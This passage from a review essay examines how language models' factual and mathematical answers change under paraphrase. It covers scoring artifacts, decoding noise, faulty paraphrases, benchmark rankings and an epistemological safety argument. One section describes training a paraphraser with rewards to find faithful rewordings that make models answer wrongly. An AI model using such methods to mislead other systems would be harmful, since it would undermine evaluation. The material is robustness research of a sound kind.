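| 4B | 20.3 → 18.8 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 |
| 8B | 16.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 |
| 14B | 16.3 → 19.2 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 2.9 |
| 32B | 15.0 → 20.5 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 |

Averaged over the four sets, larger models were generally more consistent, and reasoning made every size except the smallest more consistent. On SimpleQA, however, reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six sizes. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which a model can't easily work out if it doesn't remember them. Reasoning hardly changed accuracy there, but it did change how often some models tried to answer. The smallest model abstained on 90% of the original questions without reasoning and on 38% with it, but still got fewer than 1% right, so reasoning gave it more wrong answers to switch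 to or from when a question was reworded.

The results for Qwen-3 32B on TruthfulQA also cover different sets of questions, 388 without reasoning and 275 with it, apparently because questions dropped out when the graders disagreed. Reasoning may therefore look better or worse than it would if both results covered the same questions.

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and those available in late 2026 are much stronger. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly newer models by rewording multiple-choice questions in three ways and recording the largest fall in accuracy. Averaged over six sets of questions, this fall was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5. GPT-5 was run with minimal reasoning and might well have done better with more. These are still changes in overall accuracy, which can hide changes on individual questions.

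### Asking the model to paraphrase for itself

If a model knows an answer but produces it only for some wordings of the question, considering several wordings at once might help. Faghih and colleagues tested this on part of SimpleQA by telling seven models to write several paraphrases of each question, use them to understand what the user wanted, and then give one answer. The table shows the percentages before and after. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of attempted answers that were correct.

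| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 | 19 → 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 | 44 → 45 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 | 45 → 49 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 | 9 → 10 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 | 21 → 16 |
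| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 | 17 → 5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 | 5 → 5 |

Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, which Faghih and colleagues describe as an improvement, but the same six also gave more wrong answers because they abstained less. For every 100 questions, Qwen-3 8B gave about one more correct answer and 28 more wrong ones, which looks more like guessing than recovering knowledge. The strongest evidence for the method comes from GPT-4.1, whose correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points with almost no increase in wrong ones. GPT-4o abstained more often and gave fewer correct answers, but it was right more often when it did answer.

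This is also a reason to be cautious about at-least-one accuracy, which Faghih and colleagues treat as a measure of hidden knowledge. A model whose answers switch between Canberra and Sydney will probably say "Canberra" at least once across several paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues argue that a model is very unlikely to name the right city by chance because there are thousands of cities, but this model is choosing between only two.

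### Can rigid scoring explain the changes?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. A model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. If the correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a program that compares words gives it only half marks. Changing the prompt can easily change the form of the answer, which such a program then records as a change in accuracy.

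To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates and greedy decoding. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Three of the sets were multiple-choice and three were open-ended. The usual rigid method scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, not by what it writes. The alternative was to use Gemini 2.0 Flash to check whether each written answer matched the correct one.

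The scoring method sometimes made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini graded the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Model rankings also became more stable. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order.

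Rule-based grading can work well if the rules are good enough. On competition mathematics, a program that simplified expressions and checked whether they were equal gave almost the same rank correlation as grading by Gemini (both about 0.96). Hua and colleagues also tested two older models, Llama-2 and the first Mistral 7B, and found that grading by a language model made their scores much steadier. They conclude that even the older models were less sensitive to wording than people thought.

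This is a strong objection to studies that report large changes in accuracy under rigid scoring, such as the 76-point gap that Sclar and colleagues found between formats. It is much weaker against the results on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had three students grade the answers to 50 questions from each set, with one model per set. All 12 templates led to the same grade on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Even when people did the grading, the model's success depended on the template for about a quarter of the questions. Hua and colleagues call 73% notably high, which is fair if one cares about average scores, but it is rather low for strict accuracy.

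The highest agreement was 88%, for GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA. Much of that agreement probably comes from questions the model got wrong every time, since it answered only about 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the tests by Faghih and colleagues.

The 12 templates also kept the wording of each question. They changed the instructions and the layout of the options, or added a line such as "Channel your inner detective" before the question. A model could handle all of these changes and still fail when the question is reworded. Faghih and colleagues did reword the questions. They used language models as graders on the factual sets, so the objection that scoring misses correct answers in unusual forms mostly doesn't apply to those results. It might apply to some of their results on mathematics, which a program graded.

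Instructions alone can sometimes have a large effect on accuracy. In *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models over 16,000 multiple-choice factual questions and varied only the instructions. A more concise instruction lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B by 26.5 points and raised that of Granite 3.3 8B by 14.8, the most extreme results among the 18 models. Scoring problems don't easily explain these changes, because the models only had to name a letter, and fewer than 1% of their replies were invalid with the standard instruction. But "I don't know" was one of the options, so some of the change may come from the models being more or less willing to answer.

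### Separating the wording from noise

Deterministic decoding rules out random draws, but even greedy decoding doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. Servers handle many prompts in one batch, and the order of addition depends on the batch. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

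*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the same problem across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Calculating with more digits almost eliminated it.

Researchers can allow for this noise by asking in the same wording twice. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did so with 25 models acting as judges of other texts. Each judge saw an item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. The effect of rewording is then the difference between two rates of agreement:

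$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on the same wording}$$

When the task was to decide whether a statement was true, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by 5.7 points on average. Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026, gave the same verdict 99.0% of the time when the instruction was repeated exactly and 96.0% when it was reworded. Without the exact repeats, variation that occurs even with an identical prompt can be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated the coherence of summaries, its ratings matched 61.6% of the time across wordings and 67.0% of the time on an identical prompt, so rewording lowered agreement by only 5.4 points.

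The subtraction can make a noisy judge look insensitive to wording. If a judge often contradicts itself on the same prompt, its agreement is already low, and rewording has little room to lower it further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from a judge's results on a task if its agreement on the same wording is below 90%.

The mismatch rates of Faghih and colleagues don't subtract any such baseline, so an unknown part of them may be noise. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work. They give each answer a value $Y$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and split the variance of $Y$ into two parts:

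$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}$$

The first part is large when some questions are consistently easier than others. The second is the average variance within a question. The question about Australia, with five correct answers out of six, would have a variance of $\tfrac56\times\tfrac16\approx 0.14$. The second part made up roughly half of the total for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones, but the changes to the prompts included typing errors and stray punctuation as well as paraphrases. Because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, they treat the second part as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt.

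### Faulty paraphrases add up

Meaning drift is a more serious problem for strict accuracy than for the other measures, because one faulty paraphrase can be enough to turn a success into a failure. Suppose that 4% of accepted paraphrases change the question, and that the faults are independent. The chance that a set of five contains at least one faulty paraphrase is then

$$1-0.96^5\approx 0.18$$

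A check that is right 96% of the time therefore leaves almost a fifth of the questions with a faulty paraphrase. An error rate of 4% is realistic. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of 400 machine-written paraphrases, in which 13 (3.25%) had changed a number despite instructions to preserve every number.

The calculation depends on the faults being independent. Some questions are harder to reword than others, so the faults probably cluster in fewer sets than calculated. If all the faults fell on the same questions, only 4% of the sets would be affected. A faulty paraphrase does no harm if it has the same correct answer as the original. Majority voting largely avoids the problem, because one faulty paraphrase rarely changes the majority.

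The risk is greatest on GSM8K, where people disagreed with Faghih and colleagues' programs on 7.6% of the pairs and each problem had about eight paraphrases. If every disagreement was a faulty paraphrase and the faults were independent, about half of the problems would have at least one. That would be more than enough to explain why GPT-4.1's accuracy was 94.0% on the original wordings but its strict accuracy was only 70.0%.

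The averages on GSM8K also suggest that some paraphrases are faulty. For all 13 models, average accuracy was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than accuracy on the original wording, and strong models lost about as much as weak ones. This would be expected if about one paraphrase in twenty had a different correct answer, since every model would lose marks on those paraphrases. Memorisation of the original problems might produce a similar pattern, so the averages alone can't establish that the paraphrases are faulty.

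Faghih and colleagues tested for the problem directly by repeating the GSM8K analysis with their stricter filters, which add a second judge. The table shows the mismatch rates in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Original filter | With GPT-5 as second judge | With GPT-5.4-mini as second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
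| Qwen-3 32B | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 13.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.7 | 18.8 | 19.2 |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that stricter filtering doesn't change the overall pattern, and for the weaker models this is clearly right. For the stronger ones, adding GPT-5 removed between a quarter and a half of the mismatches, so faulty paraphrases may have caused a good part of their apparent instability. These numbers are small, however, with GPT-4.1's mismatches falling from about 30 problems to about 19. The gap between strict and at-least-one accuracy also remained substantial under both filters, but discarding paraphrases would narrow this gap even if none of them were faulty.

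They did not repeat the test on the factual sets, where people had found fewer faults. On TruthfulQA the rate of disagreement was only 2.0%. At that rate, with eight paraphrases per question (an assumption based on GSM8K), independent faults would affect about 15% of questions. Even if GPT-4.1 failed every affected question, this would explain only about 11 of the 18 points between its accuracy on the original wordings and its strict accuracy. The other 7 points would have to come from real sensitivity to wording, abstentions or noise.

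## Factual and reasoning errors after rewording

Noise, scoring and faulty paraphrases explain only some of the changes in models' answers, and the share they leave unexplained depends partly on what the question requires. To answer a factual question, a model mostly has to produce information from its training data. To solve a mathematics problem, it also has to work out which quantities matter and what to do with them, so rewording can mislead or help it in more ways.

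### Early models and facts with a blank

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of factual answers under rewording. It introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's manufacturer. For example, "*Homeland* premiered on …" and "*Homeland* originally aired on …" are two patterns for the network that first showed a television series. The models tested were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence instead of continuing a text.

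The researchers measured consistency only on the 31 relations that have a single right answer, because a model can name two different neighbours of Greece without contradicting itself. They also made the models choose among the answers listed for each relation, so the models always filled a birthplace blank with a place. A fact with $n$ patterns has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and consistency is the share of pairs that get the same answer. A model that answers "Canberra" to five patterns and "Sydney" to a sixth is consistent on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%.

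BERT-large was the most consistent of the models, at 61.1%. It scored much higher on capitals (92%) than on ownership (44%). It was correct 48.1% of the time on the standard patterns but only 29.5% of the time on every pattern, so roughly two in five of its correct answers failed in some other pattern. It was correct on at least one pattern 65.7% of the time.

In one example, BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in …" with Amsterdam, but it completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to …" with Madagascar. The patterns aren't strictly equivalent, because someone born in Amsterdam is also native to the Netherlands, but Madagascar is wrong on any reading. The model also completed three patterns about the maker of Yahoo! Messenger with Microsoft, so its answers were consistent but wrong.

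Consistency is easy to achieve if accuracy doesn't matter. A program that always gives the most common answer for a relation is 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Elazar and colleagues also trained the smaller BERT-base to give similar predictions across the patterns of three relations, then tested it on 25 others. Its consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and its strict accuracy from 27.3% to 33.2%. When they left out the usual training on missing words, consistency rose to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

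### A program that looks for troublesome paraphrases

Yu and colleagues trained a program, Hallucination-R1, to find faithful paraphrases that make a model give wrong answers, whereas ParaRel's patterns were not chosen for causing errors. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. For each question, the program wrote a group of paraphrases, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

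The first of the two training stages rewarded the program for changing the wording without changing the question. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each paraphrase was faithful. Unfaithful paraphrases received 0 points, and faithful ones received 1 point plus a diversity score $D$ of up to 1 for differing from the other faithful paraphrases in their group.

In the second stage, another copy of Qwen2.5-3B answered the paraphrases. The researchers used only about 7,000 questions that this model had answered correctly in their original wording. DeepSeek-V3 gave each answer an error score $E$, which was 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a near miss such as a broader category, and 2 for a wrong answer. The reward for a faithful paraphrase was then

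$$R=\begin{cases}1+D+E & \text{if } E>0\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } E=0\end{cases}$$

Starting with this stage would have worked badly, because an untrained program would have earned too few rewards to learn much from them.

Yu and colleagues then tested eight models on three sets of factual questions, counting only questions the model had first answered correctly. The single-paraphrase error rate is the share of these questions for which one paraphrase was faithful and the model answered it wrongly. The worst-of-five error rate is the share for which at least one of five paraphrases was faithful and the model answered it wrongly. The table gives both rates in percent for five of the models.

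| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.9 → 26.0 | 8.3 → 17.6 | 6.2 → 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1 → 50.3 | 49.8 → 65.4 | 41.9 → 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8 → 51.4 | 46.3 → 60.8 | 41.7 → 54.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 34.8 → 71.1 | 36.5 → 80.9 | 55.1 → 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 → 86.7 | 37.6 → 82.2 | 48.0 → 87.0 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-3B had almost the same single-paraphrase rate on SimpleQuestions, but very different worst-of-five rates. If the other four paraphrases were about as hard as the first, then on questions where each model failed at least once, DeepSeek-V3 failed on about four of the five paraphrases and Qwen2.5-3B on a little over two. DeepSeek-V3's correct answer to the original was therefore the exception on those questions, perhaps because the original wording was lucky, the paraphrases shared a fault, or the question had several defensible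 answers and the dataset listed only one.

Some of the failures are not false answers to the same question. People accepted slightly fewer of the paraphrases than DeepSeek-V3 did, which suggests that at least one accepted paraphrase in twenty was faulty. That rate could explain much of GPT-5's 6.2% on TruthfulQA, but little of the 40% to 55% for the other models in the table. On PopQA, the researchers graded answers by exact match, so a correct answer in an unexpected form may have counted as an error. In one of their examples of an error, a model answered "Spanish" to the original question and "unknown" to the paraphrase, which is closer to an abstention than to a false belief.

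Training the paraphraser made its paraphrases cause more failures, but part of the measured increase came from the judge accepting more of them. LLaMA-3.1-8B's single-paraphrase failure rate on TruthfulQA was 34.0% with paraphrases from the untrained Qwen2.5-3B, 39.3% after the first stage of training and 55.1% after the second. The share of paraphrases the judge accepted also rose, from 65% to 87%, and only accepted paraphrases can count as failures. Dividing by these acceptance rates gives a failure rate among accepted paraphrases of about 53% before training and 63% after it.

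A strong model could write equally troublesome paraphrases without special training. DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases produced a single-paraphrase rate of 50.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 45.5% for Hallucination-R1's. Both models had instructions to write confusing paraphrases, using devices such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. Users could less easily have typed such wordings, which weakens the case for treating the errors as nearby. But the paraphrases that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong were not much longer or more deeply nested than the ones it got right, so complicated grammar alone does not explain the failures.

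Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the paraphrases, each paired with the right answer. On new SimpleQuestions items, the share of questions it answered correctly in every one of up to eight paraphrases rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The same pattern appeared on PopQA and with paraphrases written by other programs. Training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on facts it could already produce for some wordings, rather than teaching it many new ones.

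### Scores and rankings on whole benchmarks

Researchers usually paraphrase entire benchmarks to check whether published scores and rankings hold up. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They tested 34 models, most of them open, on the original and paraphrased questions. On average, a model gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

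The comparison used 1,000 samples, in which each question appeared in one of its six wordings at random. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, 28 models scored above the typical range of these samples on the original wording, five scored within it, and one scored below it. These counts show the direction of the effect better than its size. Because each sample contains thousands of questions, the sampled scores differ very little, and a fall of well under one point after rewording can put the original score outside the range.

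Lunardi and colleagues call the drop significant but give no average figure. The models' original accuracy averages 0.59 over the six benchmarks, while their accuracy on the first and the last paraphrase averages 0.54. This suggests a drop of roughly five percentage points, though the averages may not cover comparable questions.

Paraphrasing hardly changed the models' rankings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. So when one model is clearly better than another, paraphrasing rarely changes which one scores higher, even though it changes many individual answers.

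Among models with more than 15 billion weights, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the relation was reversed (−0.51), which Lunardi and colleagues find hard to explain fully. This may be because some weak models always picked the same option number, which would make them perfectly consistent regardless of the question. In the paper's table of scores, several weak models have the same or almost the same accuracy as each other on every benchmark, all close to the 25% expected from guessing, as would happen if each did this.

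Choi (2025) built the *RoParQ* benchmark from questions that a model answered reliably in some wordings but not in others. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased questions from four existing sets, three of general knowledge and one of mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B then answered each of the three wordings with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept a question only if the model was right in all eight orders for one or two of the wordings, but not for all three.

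Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy before this selection is a fairer measure of the effect of rewording. On general knowledge, it was 78.5% for the original questions, 77.0% for Gemini's paraphrases and 79.2% for Claude's. On mathematics, it was 59.7%, 53.8% and 58.2%. Even so, 24% of the general questions and 39% of the mathematical ones met the condition for selection. A wording fails if even one of its eight answers is wrong, so these shares include some small changes in accuracy.

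Choi measures consistency by taking the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question, averaging it over the $n$ questions and converting it to a logarithm:

$$\text{XParaCon}=-\log_2\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{SD}_i\Bigr)$$

A score one point higher means half the average deviation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on general knowledge at 3.43, an average deviation of about 9 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19, or about 22 points, but Choi chose the questions because this model was unstable on them, so the comparison is unfair to it. Claude and Gemini, which came first and third on general knowledge, may also have benefited from answering paraphrases they had written themselves.

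The most accurate model was not always the most consistent. Llama-3.1-405B was slightly more accurate than Claude on general knowledge (88.2% against 87.6%) but less consistent than Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. Larger models were not always more consistent either. On mathematics, the small Qwen3-4B was more consistent than every model except Claude.

### Reworded science questions

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) consists of multiple-choice school science questions, some of which require reasoning and others little more than recalling a fact. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B about 300 questions from each of ARC's two parts. Each model answered paraphrases written by the other.

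On the easier part, Qwen's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% and Mistral's from 84% to 74%. On the harder part, Qwen's fell from 89% to 83% and Mistral's from 75% to 69%. Most flips were from correct to incorrect, but some went the other way. A drop of six points on 300 questions is a net loss of 18 correct answers.

The automatic checks tested only whether the paraphrases were non-empty, different from the original and long enough, not whether they kept its meaning. Navarro Carranza acknowledges finding some that had added or left out information. In Choi's results, Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, lost only 1.5 points on general knowledge when Gemini reworded the questions and gained 0.7 when Claude did. The questions were different, but the comparison suggests that a good part of the drop on ARC came from weak paraphrasing. A smaller bias understates the drop, because the test kept the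 original question whenever no paraphrase passed the checks.

### What counts as rewording a mathematics problem

Tests of mathematical robustness often change more than a problem's wording, and their results are easy to confuse. Suppose the original problem is "Tom buys 3 pens at $2 each. How much does he spend?"

| Change | New problem | Answer | Is it a paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure rewording | What does Tom pay for 3 pens that cost $2 each? | $6 | Yes |
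| New numbers | Tom buys 4 pens at $3 each. How much does he spend? | $12 | No |
| Irrelevant clause | Tom buys 3 pens at $2 each. Two of them are blue. How much does he spend? | $6 | No, because it adds information |
| Extra step | Tom buys 3 pens at half of $4 each. How much does he spend? | $6 | No, because it adds work |

Changing the numbers in a question makes it a different question, so a model's error on the new version does not directly count against the question-relative safety of its first answer. GSM-Symbolic is a well-known test of this kind, based on school word problems. Faghih and colleagues cite it for large changes in performance after small symbolic changes or the addition of irrelevant clauses. Those results are evidence about how well models reason, but not about paraphrase.

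A rewritten problem can keep the same answer without being a paraphrase. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), one model rewrites problems to make other models more likely to fail. It is instructed to preserve the core meaning and the answer, but also to introduce complexity. A failure on such a problem could come from the new wording or from the added difficulty.

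*RIDE* (2025) labels some of its rewrites as surface changes that require the same depth of reasoning as the original. It reports that these rewrites lower accuracy even on easy questions. Its definition of robustness requires a model to stay correct on the vast majority of rewrites that keep the meaning. Like Pritchard's version of safety, this definition allows an occasional error.

*CombEval* (2026) checks rewordings more mechanically. A model turns counting problems written in a formal language into varied stories. A model then translates each story back into the formal language, a solver computes the answer, and a program compares it with the original answer. This catches a story that has lost a condition if the loss changes the count. It would miss a changed problem that has the same answer, and the translation back could contain mistakes.

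### Why a restatement can make a problem easier

The best-known examples of reworded mathematics problems come from older models. In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase school word problems from GSM8K and then solve both versions. They sampled 40 attempts at each version and recorded the solve rate, the share that reached the right answer. In the most extreme example, paraphrasing raised the solve rate from 5% to 100%.

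The solve rate rose by more than 25 percentage points for 11.7% of the paraphrases and fell by more than 25 points for 13%. Random sampling explains little of these changes. Even for a problem that the model solves half the time, two runs of 40 attempts on identical wording would differ by more than 25 points only about 3% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues took their published examples from four sets of problems, choosing ones with large differences. The examples show that restating a problem can have several effects.

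| What changed | Original | Restated |
|---|---|---|
| Jenna "has 4 roommates" became Jenna shares "with 4 other people" | 15% | 95% |
| The quarters a customer "leaves with" became the quarters she gets "as change" | 0% | 55% |
| A list of lines to draw on a clock face disappeared, leaving only the rule for drawing them | 5% | 50% |
| "Probability" became "chance", with other small changes | 25% | 80% |
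| "One of each for everyone" became "both vanilla and chocolate" | 80% | 25% |

In the first problem, the people in a flat share a $100 monthly electricity bill equally. The right answer is $240 a year each, because Jenna and her four roommates all pay, but GPT-3.5 usually answered $300, as if only the roommates did. The restatement makes it clearer that Jenna pays too. The original wording can be read either way, so the model may have given a reasonable answer to a slightly different question.

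The restatement about the quarters makes the problem slightly easier because it states that the customer leaves with her change, which a reader of the original has to infer. Putting the question before the details, or removing details that repeat a rule, can also help a solver see what to calculate. Students sometimes benefit from restating a problem for the same reason.

None of this explains the result on the probability problem, which was to find the chance that a random whole number from 1 to 100 is divisible by 2 but not by 3. Both versions are equally clear, so a competent reader would gain nothing from the restatement, yet the model's success rate rose from a quarter to four fifths. Cases like this are the strongest evidence of sensitivity to wording alone.

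The last example is a faulty paraphrase. Howie is buying two cupcakes for each of 27 people, one of each flavour, so he needs 54. The paraphrase mentions both flavours but no longer makes clear that each person gets one of each, and the model's most common answer was 27. Zhou and colleagues did not check their paraphrases for faithfulness, so an unknown share of the falls in solve rate probably comes from errors like this. Ambiguity in the original problems probably inflates the gains in a similar way.

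A single paraphrase did slightly more harm than good. When GPT-3.5 took a majority vote over its 40 attempts, its accuracy on GSM8K was 76.3% with the original wording and 72.2% with one paraphrase. It also lost about four points on each of the other three sets. Spreading the 40 attempts over eight paraphrases raised its accuracy on GSM8K to 79.3%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because a helpful paraphrase leads most attempts to the same right answer, while a harmful one usually scatters them over many wrong answers, which rarely win a vote.

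The effect was smaller for a stronger model on easy problems. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 98 of 100 GSM8K problems whether or not it used paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues cite *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing on LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2025) as further evidence that paraphrasing can substantially change how well models do on mathematics.

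### The newest models tested

The newest model in the factual tests is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The mathematics tests include more recent models. *Magenta* (2026), published in September, used problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. DeepSeek-V4-Flash paraphrased every problem, keeping its quantities, conditions and goal, and the researchers checked each paraphrase with OpenAI's Codex.

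K2-Horizon-375B scored 90.0% on the original problems and 86.7% on the paraphrases, while K2-Horizon-7B scored 80.0% and 70.0%. The competition has 30 problems a year, so these scores are consistent with a net loss of one problem for the larger model and three for the smaller. Noise or a single faulty paraphrase could easily produce a difference of one problem.

Both models solved every problem in both wordings when they used Magenta, which connects a model's reasoning to Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. These checks can catch reasoning errors however the problem is worded. They cannot by themselves show that the formal problem matches the English one, so a model could still misread a paraphrase and prove the wrong statement. This did not affect the final answers on these problems.

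Strong models can still be sensitive to other small changes in a prompt. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 in thinking mode lost an average of 14.7 percentage points, on 100 items per task, when about one word in ten contained a wrong letter from a neighbouring key. This was the largest loss among the leading models tested, and scores fell most on mathematics problems. Typing errors affected GPT-5.4 even when it reasoned step by step, although such reasoning made most of the Qwen 3 models steadier when Faghih and colleagues reworded their questions.

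## Whether one failed paraphrase makes a correct answer unsafe

Suppose a test has ruled out noise, bad grading and meaning drift, and a failure remains. The model answered "Canberra" when a user asked for Australia's capital, but it answers "Sydney" to an ordinary paraphrase. The argument that it never knew the answer has four premises:

1. The model truly believes that Canberra is the capital.
2. The user could easily have asked the same question in the other words.
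3. The model would then have believed something false on the same basis.
4. A belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that the believer could not easily have believed something false on the same basis.

If all four are true, the model does not know that Canberra is the capital. Some philosophers would deny that the model has beliefs, that a new wording leaves the basis unchanged, or that knowledge requires safety. But someone who accepts all three claims can still resist the argument, because "something false" covers more than the simplest version of safety rules out.

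### The fact that stays fixed

Sosa's formula, the plainest version of the safety condition, concerns only the proposition actually believed, and rewording the question cannot make that proposition false. If a model asked for Australia's capital answered "Canberra" to one wording in a thousand and "Sydney" to all the others, its belief would still be safe when it answered "Canberra".

Many safety theorists have therefore widened the condition to cover other propositions, a move that Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, calls globalizing it. Let $w$ range over nearby worlds, let $B_w(q)$ mean that the person believes $q$ in $w$ on the same basis, and let $R$ be the set of propositions that count. The two conditions are then

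$$\text{Narrow:}\quad \forall w\,\bigl(B_w(p)\rightarrow p\text{ is true in }w\bigr)$$

$$\text{Wide:}\quad \forall w\;\forall q\in R\,\bigl(B_w(q)\rightarrow q\text{ is true in }w\bigr)$$

The model's answer to the paraphrase violates the wide condition if $R$ includes the proposition that Sydney is the capital. Safety theorists disagree about what belongs in $R$. The table's last column is for a model that also wrongly names Salzburg as the capital of Austria.

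| Version | What $R$ includes | Does "Sydney" count? | Does "Salzburg" count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sosa's formula | Only p | No | No |
| Question-relative safety | Answers to the question that p answers | Yes | No |
| Pritchard's | Anything the person believes on the same basis | Yes, if the basis is the same | Yes, if the basis is the same |
| Williamson's | Propositions close to p | Yes, if the basis is close enough | Only if the proposition and the basis are both close enough |

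Williamson lets the basis vary slightly as well as the proposition, so a false belief formed on a slightly different basis can count against safety. His version suits paraphrases well because two wordings need not produce answers in exactly the same way. But "close" is as vague for propositions and bases as it is for worlds.

### A false answer to the same question

Question-relative safety comes from the philosopher Brian Ball, who develops it in two steps in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*. In the first step, a belief that p is unsafe if the believer could easily have formed a false belief about whether p. If a mathematician believes Fermat's Last Theorem because of a coin toss, her belief is unsafe, because the coin could easily have led her to believe that the theorem was false.

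This first version almost covers the model's mistake about Australia. "Sydney" does not strictly answer whether Canberra is the capital, but it implies "no" if Australia has only one capital. The second step avoids this assumption by using the question that the belief most saliently answers, here "What is the capital of Australia?"

Ball leaves open what makes a question salient, but allows that it may be something in the believer's situation rather than in the conversation of people discussing the belief. That possibility fits the idea that a language model's prompt supplies the question.

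Nozick's older account of knowledge also supports the view that the failed paraphrase matters. Besides sensitivity, it requires that in cases where p is true, if the person has a belief about whether p, they believe that p. Ball notes that Nozick was already tacitly appealing to a question here. Rewording can test this condition, though not sensitivity, because Canberra remains the capital while the model comes to believe otherwise.

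### Answers that could not have been false

In mathematics, a true statement is true in every possible world, not only in nearby ones. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes Mathema, who uses a calculator to find 12 × 13 without realising that it produces answers at random. It happens to show 156. Her belief that 12 × 13 is 156 could not have been false, but she obviously doesn't know it.

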